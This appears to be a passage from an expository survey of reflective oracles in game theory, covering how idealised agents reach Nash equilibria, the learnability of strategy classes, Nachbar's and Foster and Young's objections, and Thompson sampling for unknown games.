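In Fallenstein and colleagues' model, an agent represents its world as a program W that can consult the oracle and contains the agent's own program. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W first draws a candidate world at random, with probabilities given by the agent's beliefs. To evaluate an action a, the agent considers W(a), the same world with the agent's output replaced by a. This is causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause.

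Let u be the agent's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Let E be a program that runs W(1) and W(0) and then returns 1 with probability

[u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1] / 2.

E returns 1 with a probability of one half plus half the expected advantage of action 1. The agent sends the oracle the single query (E, 1/2) and takes the answer as its action, without running E itself. If action 1 is better, E returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must answer 1. If action 0 is better, the oracle must answer 0. If the two are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal.

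Suppose action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

Wyeth and colleagues note that estimating both expected utilities ever more precisely and choosing the larger doesn't work when the two are equal, as they always are for a player in a mixed equilibrium.

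The same procedure works unchanged if the world contains another agent of the same kind. E runs the world, and so runs the opponent's program, but that program stops at once because it only sends one query and returns the answer. Each agent's query is about a program that refers to the other's code, but neither agent waits for the other to finish a simulation.

### Why these agents play a Nash equilibrium

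If all players choose in this way, each one maximizes its expected payoff given the probabilities with which the others actually act, as a Nash equilibrium requires. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities form an equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers all the players' queries correctly. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires players to know each other's conjectures. Here each agent has a description of the others' programs, and the oracle replaces knowledge of what they expect.

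In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1 wins with probability y if she shows heads and 1 − y if she shows tails, so her program E returns 1 with probability [y − (1 − y) + 1]/2 = y. In effect, she asks whether player 2 is more likely to show heads than tails. The corresponding program for player 2 returns 1 with probability 1 − x, so he in effect asks whether player 1 is more likely to show tails than heads.

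Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so x and y must both be one half, and the oracle must give each player either answer with equal probability. If y were above one half, for example, the oracle would have to answer "heads" to player 1 and therefore "tails" to player 2, so y would be 0.

This explains how players can randomise in exactly the right proportions without having a reason to. Each player takes an optimal action, and the randomness comes from the oracle, whose answers would be false if it didn't randomise. A player's proportions can depend on the other player's payoffs. Suppose player 1 gets 1 for matching on heads but only 0.5 for matching on tails, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. Player 1 is then indifferent when y = 0.5(1 − y), so the oracle must make player 2 show heads one third of the time.

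The result depends on player 2 choosing by this query. If he instead ran a program that always showed tails, the oracle would correctly report this to player 1, who would show tails and win.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, every reflective oracle leads these agents to defect. Let action 1 be cooperation, and divide the payoffs by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1. If the other player cooperates with probability c, the expected advantage of cooperating is −(1 + c)/5, so E returns 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and the oracle must answer 0. The agents defect even if they run identical programs, because each evaluates its actions by changing its own output while holding the other's fixed.

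Fallenstein and colleagues compare their construction to ratifiability, an idea that the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard described in 1998. An action is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility after the agent accounts for the evidence that she will choose it. In matching pennies between players who predict each other accurately, tossing a coin is ratifiable but showing heads is not, because a player who learns that she will show heads should expect her opponent to have foreseen it. A reflective oracle imposes a similar condition on all the players' strategies together.

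### The oracle decides which equilibrium

Suppose both players win if they show the same side of a coin and lose if they don't. Each player's query in effect asks whether the other is more likely to show heads. A reflective oracle can answer "heads" to both players, "tails" to both, or toss a separate fair coin for each. In the last case they fail to match half the time, and neither player can improve the odds alone because each is already giving a best response.

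Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. One can fix the answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities, and the fixed-point theorem then guarantees that consistent answers to all other queries exist. The outcome may even depend on trivial details of the players' code. If two pairs of players face the same game but their code differs slightly, they send different queries, and the same oracle may lead one pair to match and the other to toss coins.

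So the construction explains why players are in equilibrium, but not why they are in a particular one. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as a device that selects a "commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about each other. Canning's restricted sets of programs, from 1992, similarly came with a rule for choosing among equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues do not claim to have explained which equilibrium players reach. They conclude that game theory doesn't need to treat players as a special kind of object, and for that purpose it helps that their agents can reproduce every equilibrium.

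### All players must share the oracle

The theorem also requires every player to consult the same oracle. In the coin-matching game, suppose player 1's oracle answers "heads" to both players' queries and player 2's oracle answers "tails" to both. Each oracle is reflective. Player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails, each certain of winning, and both lose. Player 1's oracle correctly describes what player 2's program would do if it used that oracle, but player 2 uses a different one.

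Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a program with access to the same oracle as the agent can compute the laws of physics. They defend this as an idealisation. Real agents have limited computing power, but the perfect Bayesian reasoner is a tractable first approximation, and much of statistics and economics relies on it. Models of idealised AI agents such as AIXI usually separate the agent from its environment. A model without that separation could help researchers tell which features of real systems come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the environment.

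Wyeth and colleagues think limit-computability makes the assumption "at least distantly plausible" for people. People should expect others to have roughly the same computing power as themselves, and because that power is limited, any chain of reasoning about each other's reasoning must stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. But they call it critical that everyone uses the same oracle, and they find this hard to justify, so their result makes Nash equilibrium natural only to the extent that a common oracle is.

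Limit-computability does little to remove this difficulty. The search procedure of Leike and colleagues must pick one acceptable approximation at each stage, and it may reach a different oracle if it lists the queries or tries the candidates in a different order. Two players who each ran such a search would first have to agree on these orders. They would also have to act without knowing whether their approximations had settled.

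Wyeth and colleagues see a better case for a shared oracle when a single agent uses it to predict both itself and its environment. The agent then has nobody to coordinate with, and the environment doesn't have to use the oracle, as long as the agent considers that environment possible. More speculatively, they suggest that members of the same culture, or parts of a single mind, might be similar enough for a shared oracle to be a reasonable model.

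### Oracles that favour better outcomes

An oracle that has to choose among equilibria could choose good ones. An online post, *reflective oracles and superationality*, discussed whether agents with reflective oracles could do better than a Nash equilibrium. In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) outlined a proposal he had developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that gives the answers that are best for the players involved when several sets of answers are consistent.

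A cooperative oracle can't help the agents described above in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is their only consistent outcome. It can help players that run a different kind of program. In Garrabrant's example, each player consults the oracle and cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any probability c is consistent if both players share it. With the payoffs used here, each player then expects 1 + 3c − c², which rises from 1 when both always defect to 3 when both always cooperate. An ordinary reflective oracle may yield any c, whereas a cooperative oracle would yield c = 1.

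Garrabrant explains why Pareto optimality, the natural standard for a good choice, fails when it is applied to all programs at once. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. For every program with a utility function, another program has the opposite one, so any change that makes one program better off makes another worse off. Every outcome is therefore Pareto optimal.

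His remedy is to count only the programs that a computation depends on. A program depends on another if it queries the oracle about the other's output, or if a chain of such queries connects them. An onlooker who wants both prisoners to defect has no influence on the choice, because neither prisoner's program refers to him. Garrabrant called this definition of dependence clunky because it is based on how the programs are written rather than on what they compute, and he said that finding a better one was a hard problem.

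Even a cooperative oracle leaves many choices open. In the coin-matching game it would rule out separate coin tosses but would not determine whether the players choose heads or tails. In chicken it would not rule out any of the three Nash equilibria, because moving from one to another always makes somebody worse off. Garrabrant hoped to deal with bargaining by letting each player specify which outcome it considers fair and leaving the rest to the oracle, but he considered it a wide-open question how a player should define fairness.

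The proposal has remained a sketch. Garrabrant stopped writing the series because a co-author planned to turn it into a formal paper, and when a reader asked about that paper, he referred them to another online post. The mathematics also needs some work to fit the original theory. According to *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, the existing results on cooperative oracles use a different setting from the usual fixed-point proof, which works with complete tables of the oracle's answers and the programs' outputs. The post reports that the existence proof was translated from strategies to functions, but that the two settings have not been fully connected.

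## A strategy class that contains its own best responses, 2016–2025

The agents in the one-shot model know which programs the others run, so they have nothing to learn. A player without this knowledge needs a prior over the strategies she might face, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to her only if that prior allows for what the others actually do. In 2016, Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to define a class of strategies large enough for such a prior. It includes everything an ordinary program can do, as well as the Bayes-optimal behaviour of players whose priors cover the class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, posted a fuller treatment in 2025, with the first complete proof that such players converge to equilibrium in a known repeated game.

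### Gaps in the 2016 argument

Leike and colleagues defined a class of environments rather than a class of strategies. An agent's environment is everything the agent interacts with, so it includes both the rules of the game and the other players. This suited their main theorem, which is about players who don't know what game they are in. For known repeated games, they wrote only that convergence follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

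Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper gave no proof of this claim and never constructed the class of strategies it depends on. The 2016 paper also held that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is not one of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions.

The 2016 construction also assumed two actions, but the stricter definition of the oracle allows any finite number. Players with different sets of actions, such as a seller who names a price and a buyer who accepts or refuses, can't simply use separate oracles, because each oracle would have to answer queries about programs that call the other oracle. Wyeth and colleagues instead use a single oracle, and each query specifies which set of actions it is about.

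### Which strategies the class contains

The class is defined relative to a fixed reflective oracle O. A strategy belongs to the class if some program that can toss coins and consult O takes the history as input and returns each action with the probability the strategy gives it. Wyeth and colleagues call such strategies reflective-oracle computable. A program doesn't have to use the oracle, so the class includes every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, such as "always heads", tit for tat and the grim trigger. It also includes strategies that a program can follow only by consulting the oracle.

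A program can estimate the probabilities of any strategy in the class to any precision by repeated halving. Conversely, if a program can estimate a strategy's probabilities, a program can follow the strategy. Suppose the strategy shows heads with probability 1/3. The program tosses a coin to produce the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and stops once the digits determine whether the number is above or below 1/3, which takes two tosses on average. It shows heads if the number is below 1/3.

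Each oracle defines its own class of strategies. If the oracle is limit-computable, so is every strategy in the class. Every such class is countable, because there are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each member positive probability.

### Listing the class

To use such a prior, a program needs a list of the strategies the prior covers. No program can list exactly those deterministic programs that return an action after every history. If one could, a new program could use the list to do, in round t, the opposite of what the t-th program would do. The new program would always return an action, so it would be on the list at some place k. In round k it would then have to do the opposite of what it does, which is impossible.

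The oracle assigns the probability that a program never stops to one action or another, so every program defines a strategy, and the programs that always stop need not be separated from the rest. Programs that always return an action keep the strategy they already had. The completed strategies also belong to the class, because another program can find their probabilities by querying the oracle and then draw an action from them. A list of all programs is therefore also a list of the class, with many repetitions.

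### A mixture that belongs to the class

A player who doesn't know which strategy in the class her opponent uses predicts him with a mixture of them all. She can compute a best response only if she can compute the mixture. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that in Solomonoff induction, the standard theory of prediction with a prior that favours simple hypotheses, the mixture's forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses in the mixture. An oracle with definite answers doesn't help, because a stronger oracle that makes the old forecasts computable also allows new hypotheses, and the new mixture's forecasts are not computable even with that oracle.

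With a reflective oracle, the mixture can belong to its own class. Each strategy π has a weight w(π) > 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. Let π(h) be the probability that π gives to its own player's actions in the history h, given what the others do there, and let π(a | h) be the probability that it takes action a next. If a program can estimate the weights and they add up to 1, the ordinary mixture is already a strategy in the class.

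The usual simplicity priors, which give less weight to strategies that need longer programs, are harder to work with. A program can only approximate their weights from below, and the weights add up to less than 1. The mixture's forecast for the next action is a ratio of two weighted sums. Better approximations raise both sums, so the ratio may rise or fall. Wyeth and colleagues do not know whether any program can draw actions with the forecast probabilities.

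They get round the problem with a program Q that refers to its own description. Let ζ be the strategy that results when the oracle assigns Q's missing probability. After the history h, Q returns the action a with probability

Q(a | h) = Σ w(π) · [π(h) / ζ(h)] · π(a | h),

where the sum runs over all strategies in the class. Q can estimate the denominator ζ(h) to any precision by asking the oracle about Q in earlier rounds, and it never runs itself. Better approximations of the weights can now only raise the result, which is enough for Q to draw an action. Leike and colleagues had divided by the completed mixture in the same way for environments.

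The proof that ζ dominates the class goes round by round. At the start of the game, ζ gives the empty history probability 1, and the weights add up to at most 1. Suppose that ζ(h) is at least Σ w(π)·π(h) for some history h. Q's probabilities then add up to at most 1, and the oracle can only add to them. If the action a follows h, then for every π in the class

ζ(ha) = ζ(h) · ζ(a | h) ≥ ζ(h) · Q(a | h) = Σ w(π) · π(ha) ≥ w(π) · π(ha).

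The same bound therefore holds after every history, and ζ dominates each strategy π with the constant w(π). Because ζ comes from a program on the list, it belongs to the class.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two strategies, "always heads" and a fair coin, each with weight 0.3. In the first round, Q shows heads with probability 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 and tails with probability 0.15. With probability 0.4 it never stops. The oracle can therefore set ζ's probability of heads anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85. If the oracle sets it to 0.5 and the first toss is heads, Q shows heads in the second round with probability 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 and tails with probability 0.075/0.5 = 0.15. The first toss has moved the forecast towards heads, but the forecast's exact value still depends on the oracle.

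Kusum restates the theorem for predicting binary sequences and shows that the class also contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from a member's forecasts. Conversely, the forecasts of at least one dominant predictor are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class, but Kusum leaves open whether this is true of every dominant predictor. Meulemans and colleagues use a related device, an oracle that answers questions about the mixture itself.

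### A best response that belongs to the class

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 follows ζ. To choose her next action, she needs to know the highest discounted payoff she can expect after each one. A program can estimate these payoffs by working backwards from a distant round, averaging over player 2's possible moves in each round and picking player 1's better action. With γ = 0.9 and payoffs between 0 and 1, everything after the next 44 rounds is worth less than 0.01. The calculation is finite but impractical, since 44 rounds of matching pennies have about 3 × 10²⁶ possible histories.

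Estimates alone cannot settle an exact tie, so Wyeth and colleagues have the agent choose its action with the same kind of oracle query as in the one-shot model, applied to these long-run payoffs. The oracle's answer can be random only when the two actions tie, and then both are optimal.

This strategy is Bayes-optimal after every history, and it belongs to the class because a program with the oracle can follow it. Player 2 can construct his strategy in the same way. Each player's beliefs then contain a grain of truth, because ζ dominates the strategy the other player is using. The players don't need a common prior, since their weights can differ, but they need a common oracle, and the difficulties with that assumption remain.

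### Convergence in known repeated games

Consider a repeated game in which a program can compute the payoffs and everyone sees every action. Each player knows her own payoffs, believes that each opponent independently follows ζ, and plays the best response described above. Let P be the true distribution of play and Q now stand for the distribution that player 1 expects. Her own strategy contributes equally to both, so it cancels, and for every history h

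P(h) / Q(h) = Π πⱼ(h)/ζ(h) ≤ Π 1/w(πⱼ),

where the products run over her opponents j. With two opponents whose strategies each have weight 0.01, the ratio never exceeds 10,000. P is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to her beliefs, and the same is true for the other players.

All the players are also Bayes-optimal by construction, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. For every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a round after which the players always play ε-like some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium.

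Before they converge, players may act in ways that aren't part of any equilibrium. In an example from Wyeth and colleagues, a player who has often seen her opponent choose rock in rock-paper-scissors chooses paper, although in equilibrium she would choose at random. If one player follows some other strategy in the class, such as tit for tat, the rest still learn to predict her, because this requires only dominance. But play may not approach an equilibrium, since she isn't trying to maximise her payoff.

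### Even play in matching pennies

In matching pennies, the theorem implies that both players end up randomizing almost evenly between heads and tails, although neither gains anything by randomizing. The reason is easiest to see if they care only about the current round. Let y be player 1's forecast probability that player 2 will show heads, and let x be player 2's forecast probability that player 1 will. Player 1, who wants to match, shows heads if y is above one half and tails if it is below. Player 2, who wants to mismatch, shows tails if x is above one half and heads if it is below. Each player can randomize only if their own forecast is exactly one half.

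Dominance guarantees that both forecasts eventually stay less than one half away from the true probabilities. If y were then above one half, player 1 would be certain to show heads, so x would have to be above one half too. Player 2 would then be certain to show tails, and y would be wrong by more than one half, a contradiction. The same argument with the sides swapped rules out y below one half, so y must be exactly one half. If x were not also one half, player 2 would be certain to show one side, and y would be wrong by exactly one half, which is also too much. So from some round on, both forecasts are exactly one half. Because the forecast errors also tend to zero, the players' actual chances of showing heads, which now depend on the oracle, tend to one half.

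Dominance also limits the number of rounds in which the forecasts are not both one half. In every such round, at least one forecast is wrong by one half or more. If a player's prior gives the opponent's strategy weight w, the expected sum of her squared forecasting errors is at most ln(1/w)/2. Kusum uses a bound of this kind to count a predictor's errors. If w is the same for both players, the expected number of such rounds is at most 4 ln(1/w), which is about 18 for w = 0.01. A simplicity prior gives a strategy whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long a weight of about 2^(−1000), which raises the limit to about 2,800 rounds.

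Patient players also have to consider how a move affects later rounds, but their chance of playing heads still tends to one half for any γ below 1. This is because their play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0, and as ε shrinks, the ε-Nash equilibria of repeated matching pennies approach even play.

A player who always showed heads when heads and tails had the same expected payoff would do just as well by her own beliefs, but no strategy in the class does this. A program can reverse the output of any deterministic strategy in the class, so the class also contains the reversed strategy, or "evil twin". By Nachbar's argument, the original strategy therefore can't be optimal after every history.

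Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal strategies always exist, but programs with the oracle typically can't follow them. A program that settled every tie in favour of heads would have to detect ties, and no number of queries can distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference. Every optimal strategy the players can follow involves some randomness, even though they have no motive to randomise.

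### An equilibrium without learning

With the oracle, players who know one another's programs can also play an exact Nash equilibrium from the first round. Leike and colleagues stated this result in 2016 and left the proof to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Wyeth and colleagues prove it for any game that a program can simulate, whether or not the game repeats the same round.

Each player's program can read the source code of every player's program, including its own. It uses the oracle to predict what the others will do after each history and to choose a best response. As in the one-shot model, the programs all halt because they query the oracle instead of running one another.

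The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means the strategies are best responses to one another after every history, including histories that never occur. Players who have to learn generally don't achieve this, because they never see how others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, one oracle can make both players always defect and another can make both follow the grim trigger, even though both oracles give correct answers.

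The players don't learn about one another's strategies because they already know the programs. The oracle determines which equilibrium they play. This extends the one-shot result to long games but doesn't explain how players who start out ignorant of one another could reach an equilibrium.

### The escape from Nachbar's theorem

The oracle class meets all of Nachbar's conditions except purity, so his theorem doesn't rule it out. The class is learnable because ζ dominates it, and consistent because it contains a best response to ζ. It satisfies caution and symmetry because it also contains every variant that a program can produce from its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

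Purity requires that, for each randomised strategy, the class also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised strategy plays with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues describe a randomised strategy that has no such counterpart. It uses a numbered list of all the programs that can consult the oracle, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle about whether Tₜ would show heads with probability above one half after the history so far. It shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

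Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some program Tₖ that always returns an action. In round k, the oracle is certain to answer correctly about Tₖ, so the diagonal strategy does the opposite and gives probability zero to the action Tₖ returns.

The same diagonal argument proves that no program can list the ordinary deterministic programs that always return an action. It leads to no contradiction here because the oracle can answer at random. It does so when the diagonal strategy reaches its own program on the list, just as it does for L, the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

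Nachbar required pure strategies because a deterministic strategy is simpler than a randomised one, but that reason fails for best responses in this class. A program can follow the randomised version by querying the oracle each round, but even with the oracle, no program can follow a version that breaks every tie the same way. A cautious player therefore has some reason to leave the deterministic versions out of her prior, provided her opponents can do no more than a program with the oracle. An opponent who could recognise ties and always showed heads in them would be just as rational by Bayesian standards, but the convergence theorem would not cover him.

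A player may still learn something about an opponent outside the class. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor learns any rule a program can compute for part of a binary sequence, such as "every even bit repeats the one before", even if no program could produce the other bits. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule. But Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires more than predicting some of an opponent's moves.

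### Payoffs drawn from a continuum

Foster and Young's theorem holds for all beliefs, so it would still apply to the class if the class failed a condition like purity. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the random errors in the payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers in their model, because the class is countable. Their theorem for repeated games covers computable payoffs, which together have probability zero under a continuous distribution. The two theorems are consistent because they apply to different games.

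The convergence theorem still covers many games at once, since a single oracle and a single prior work for all computable payoffs. This holds even though a player's forecasts cannot depend on her own payoffs. Suppose player 1 cares only about the current round and could have either of two sets of payoffs. With one set she is indifferent when she predicts heads with probability 0.48, and with the other when she predicts it with probability 0.49. She has only one forecast after any given history, so it can't make her indifferent in both cases.

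But her moves do depend on her payoffs. If her forecast stays at 0.48 and her indifference point is 0.49, she shows tails every time, which gradually reveals that she isn't indifferent at 0.48. Different payoffs therefore lead to different histories, and forecasts that depend only on the history can eventually be right for each payoff. This works for countably many payoffs but cannot work for a continuum, because there are only countably many forecasts.

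The theorem applies to payoffs written to any finite number of digits, but more digits can delay convergence. Each extra random binary digit in a player's indifference point makes her program about one bit longer, so a simplicity prior roughly halves the weight on her strategy. For players who care only about the current round, each such digit adds about 1.4 rounds to the limit on the expected number of bad rounds. If both players' indifference points have 30 random decimal digits (about 100 binary digits), the limit rises by about 280 rounds. With infinitely many random digits, which is the case Foster and Young consider, there is no limit.

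Wyeth and colleagues also argue that the oracle can influence ζ's forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. In the example with two strategies, the oracle could set the first forecast at exactly one half. This helps explain how exact indifference is possible, but it doesn't extend the result to a continuum of payoffs. For any fixed oracle and weights, ζ is a forecasting rule, so Foster and Young's theorem applies to it. One could instead choose the oracle after seeing the payoffs, since every real number is computable with some reflective oracle, but the players' forecasts could then depend on payoffs they hadn't observed, which Foster and Young's model rules out.

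Foster and Young's underlying worry was that a rational player randomises only if her payoffs and forecasts satisfy an equation exactly, and that there is no reason to expect them to. In the oracle model they do, because the forecasts adjust until the equation holds. The adjustment has to be exact, since a player who cares only about the current round will show one side with certainty if her forecast is off by even one part in a billion. Players who maximised exactly but could only approximate the oracle would therefore probably face the same problem. Noguchi's players, whose smooth responses are only nearly optimal, can tolerate such errors.

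## Learning an unknown game, 2010–2025

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoff functions. A player who also has to learn the rules of the game cannot look up the payoff of an untried action. After each action she sees only the payoff she received and perhaps some further observation, which may not reveal what the others did. She may not even know that there are other players. To her, the game and the other players' strategies form a single environment.

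Suppose a Bayesian agent's prior gives positive probability to each environment in a large class that includes the true one. Her beliefs then contain a grain of truth. Her forecasts become accurate about what will happen if she keeps following her strategy, but they can stay wrong about what would happen if she did something else.

### A safe action and an untried one

Suppose a player can take a safe action that yields 0.95 in every round, or switch permanently to an action she has never tried. She assigns probability 0.9 to the untried action yielding 1 in every round and probability 0.1 to it yielding 0 in every round. She expects 0.9 per round from switching, less than 0.95, so she stays with the safe action. Playing it gives her no information about the untried action, so her beliefs about that action never change and she never switches.

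If the untried action pays 1, she loses 0.05 every round, even though she gave the truth a prior probability of 0.9 and all her forecasts of her own payoffs are correct. In a one-player game, a Nash equilibrium is just an optimal strategy, so she never reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 0.05.

The example depends on the switch being permanent. If she could go back after one bad round, trying the action would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95γ. This is more than 0.95 when γ is above about 0.53, so a reasonably patient player would try it once.

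Kalai and Lehrer's proof deals with mistaken beliefs about histories that never occur by changing what the opponents would do in those histories. That method doesn't work here, because the player is mistaken about the game itself.

### Priors that prevent exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that even a prior that rules out no computable environment can badly mislead a player. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealised AI agent, which is Bayes-optimal under a prior over a broad class of environments that includes all the computable ones.

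The construction starts with any such prior, with mixture Q, and any deterministic strategy s that a program can follow. It then defines an environment R that behaves exactly as Q predicts as long as the agent follows s, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior assigns R a weight of 1/2 and Q a weight of ε/2. Q and R make the same predictions while the agent follows s, so the agent's observations can't change their relative weights, and its probability for R stays at 1/(1 + ε).

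This agent values a deviation at no more than ε/(1 + ε), since it expects to get nothing if R is true. It keeps following s as long as Q predicts a payoff above ε from doing so. With ε = 0.1, for example, the agent is about 91 per cent sure that any deviation would leave it with nothing, so it values a deviation at no more than 0.091. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

Prediction alone is much less sensitive to the prior than choosing actions is. Changing the programming language used to define a simplicity prior changes the bound on a predictor's errors for a computable sequence only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that no comparable guarantee holds for AIXI, because a suitable choice of language can make it imitate almost any computable strategy.

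Leike and colleagues applied this to matching pennies between two players who don't know what game they are in. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Each could win every round by adapting to the other, but each has a dogmatic prior that leads him to expect disaster from any deviation. With γ = 0.9, player 2's discounted payoff is lowest just after a win, at about 0.30, still far more than he expects from deviating. They repeat these actions forever and never approach an equilibrium.

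Nothing in matching pennies is irreversible. The players are stuck only because they believe they might incur a permanent penalty, and they never test that belief.

### The good enough effect

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no prior, however reasonable, avoids this problem in general. If a class contains every computable environment, then for any prior that gives each of them positive probability, there is at least one where the Bayes-optimal player's payoff eventually stays one half below the best possible.

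The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an effective horizon, the number of rounds that contain all but a small share δ of the remaining discounted payoff. In one environment, a familiar action yields 1/2 and an exploratory action leads into a long corridor that yields nothing. A corridor entered in round t lasts for an effective horizon with δ = 1/t, so the player's payoff from then on is worth at most 1/t.

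After some round she never explores again. If she explored infinitely often, her true expected payoff at those times would tend to zero, and so would her estimate of that payoff, because her forecasts about her own strategy become accurate. But she always gives this environment at least its prior probability w, and she knows that the familiar action would yield 1/2 there. She must therefore expect at least w/2 from her best strategy, which contradicts an estimate that tends to zero.

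The environment could instead reward exploring with 1 in every round after she has stopped. She would still see exactly what she saw before, so she would behave the same way and keep getting 1/2. Orseau called this the "good enough effect", because a Bayesian player eventually decides that her current strategy is good enough and that more exploration isn't worthwhile.

Bayes-optimal play can succeed in narrower classes of environments. Hutter showed that it succeeds when the environment has finitely many states, each of which can always be reached again, and the effective horizon keeps growing. The player can then run ever longer experiments and still have time to benefit from them. With a constant discount factor γ, the effective horizon doesn't grow, and a dogmatic prior can prevent success even in these environments.

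### Asymptotic optimality and Thompson sampling

To describe a player who does explore enough, we need a standard that doesn't depend on her prior. Let V*(h) be the highest discounted payoff that any strategy can expect in the true environment after the history h, and let V(h) be what her own strategy can expect. Both are on the scale of a single round. Her strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the expected value of

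V*(h) − V(h)

tends to zero as the history grows. The expectation is over the histories that her own strategy produces.

To meet this standard, she must explore infinitely often, because an environment may change after she stops. She must also explore for a whole effective horizon at a time. If a reward lies at the end of a corridor that takes 40 rounds to walk, a player who turns back after one step never finds it, however often she tries.

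Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, does both. A player who uses it

1. draws one environment at random, with the probabilities given by her current posterior;
2. follows an optimal strategy for that environment for an effective horizon;
3. updates her beliefs on everything she has seen and draws again.

The share δ that defines the horizon shrinks to zero over time, so the periods between draws grow longer. If δ is 1/t and γ is 0.9, she follows a strategy drawn in round 100 for 44 rounds and one drawn in round 10,000 for 88 rounds.

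In the example with the safe action, she draws the environment in which the untried action pays 1 with probability 0.9, and then switches. If she draws the other one, she takes the safe action for an effective horizon and draws again with the same probabilities, so she is certain to switch eventually. A dogmatic prior doesn't keep her from deviating for long either. With ε = 0.1, she ignores the threat of ruin on about one draw in eleven, and if the threat is false, her first deviation disproves it.

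*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments. MIRI credits the result to a 2016 paper by Leike, Tor Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter. Thompson sampling works mainly because the posterior probability of the true environment does not fall to zero, so the player keeps drawing that environment and following the best strategy for it.

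Suppose that some false environment ρ also keeps a substantial posterior probability, and that its best strategy does badly in the true environment. If ρ predicts a high payoff from that strategy, the player discovers the error when she draws ρ and follows it. If ρ predicts a low payoff, it must predict a low payoff from every other strategy too, including the one that is truly best. She then discovers the error when she draws the true environment and follows its best strategy. In either case ρ makes a false prediction about a strategy she regularly uses, so it loses probability. Only environments whose best strategies also do well in the true one keep substantial probability.

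### Samplers that can predict other samplers

For this result to apply to games, each player's true environment must belong to the class her prior covers. That environment includes the other players, who are sampling from the same kind of prior. Leike and colleagues met this requirement by using the class of environments that a program can produce with a reflective oracle. If the game and the other players' strategies are all programs of this kind, so is their combination. The class therefore includes each player's environment, even if she has never considered that she might have opponents.

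The sampler itself must also be a program with access to the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is, by writing its strategy without any record of which environment it last drew. Let h′ be the history at the last draw, let g be the player's own actions since then, and let w(ρ | h′) be the posterior probability of the environment ρ at that draw. If σ is the sampler's strategy and π_ρ is an optimal strategy for ρ, the probability of taking action a after the history h is

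σ(a | h) = Σ w(ρ | h′) · [π_ρ(g) / σ(g)] · π_ρ(a | h),

where the sum runs over all environments in the class. The factor in brackets is a Bayesian update on the player's own actions. If she has taken the safe action since the last draw, for example, she probably drew an environment in which the safe action is best. A program with the oracle can estimate every term in the sum, so it can draw actions with these probabilities.

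This argument requires prior weights that a program can estimate and that add up to 1. The usual simplicity priors don't qualify, so drawing an environment from one might never finish. For Bayes-optimal players, Wyeth and colleagues could let the oracle complete the mixture, but sampling requires the individual weights. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the results might not add up to 1.

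### The convergence theorem

Leike and colleagues stated the main theorem in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues restated it in 2025. Under the theorem, limit-computable strategies exist for which, in any computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that each player plays an ε-best response tends to 1 over time. The game need not be repeated, and it may hide some of the players' actions from one another. The strategies don't have to be designed for a particular game.

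The proof is short, given that the sampler is asymptotically optimal. A player plays an ε-best response when V*(h) − V(h) is below ε. This difference is never negative, so if its expected value is 0.001, the probability that it is 0.01 or more is at most one tenth. As the expected value tends to zero, so does this probability. With a fixed number of players, the probability that any of them fails to play an ε-best response also tends to zero, so their strategies come to form an ε-Nash equilibrium. These strategies are limit-computable because some reflective oracles are.

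The result differs from the one for known repeated games in several ways.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| **What a player sees** | Everyone's actions | Her own payoffs and observations |
| **How she chooses** | Bayes-optimally | By Thompson sampling |
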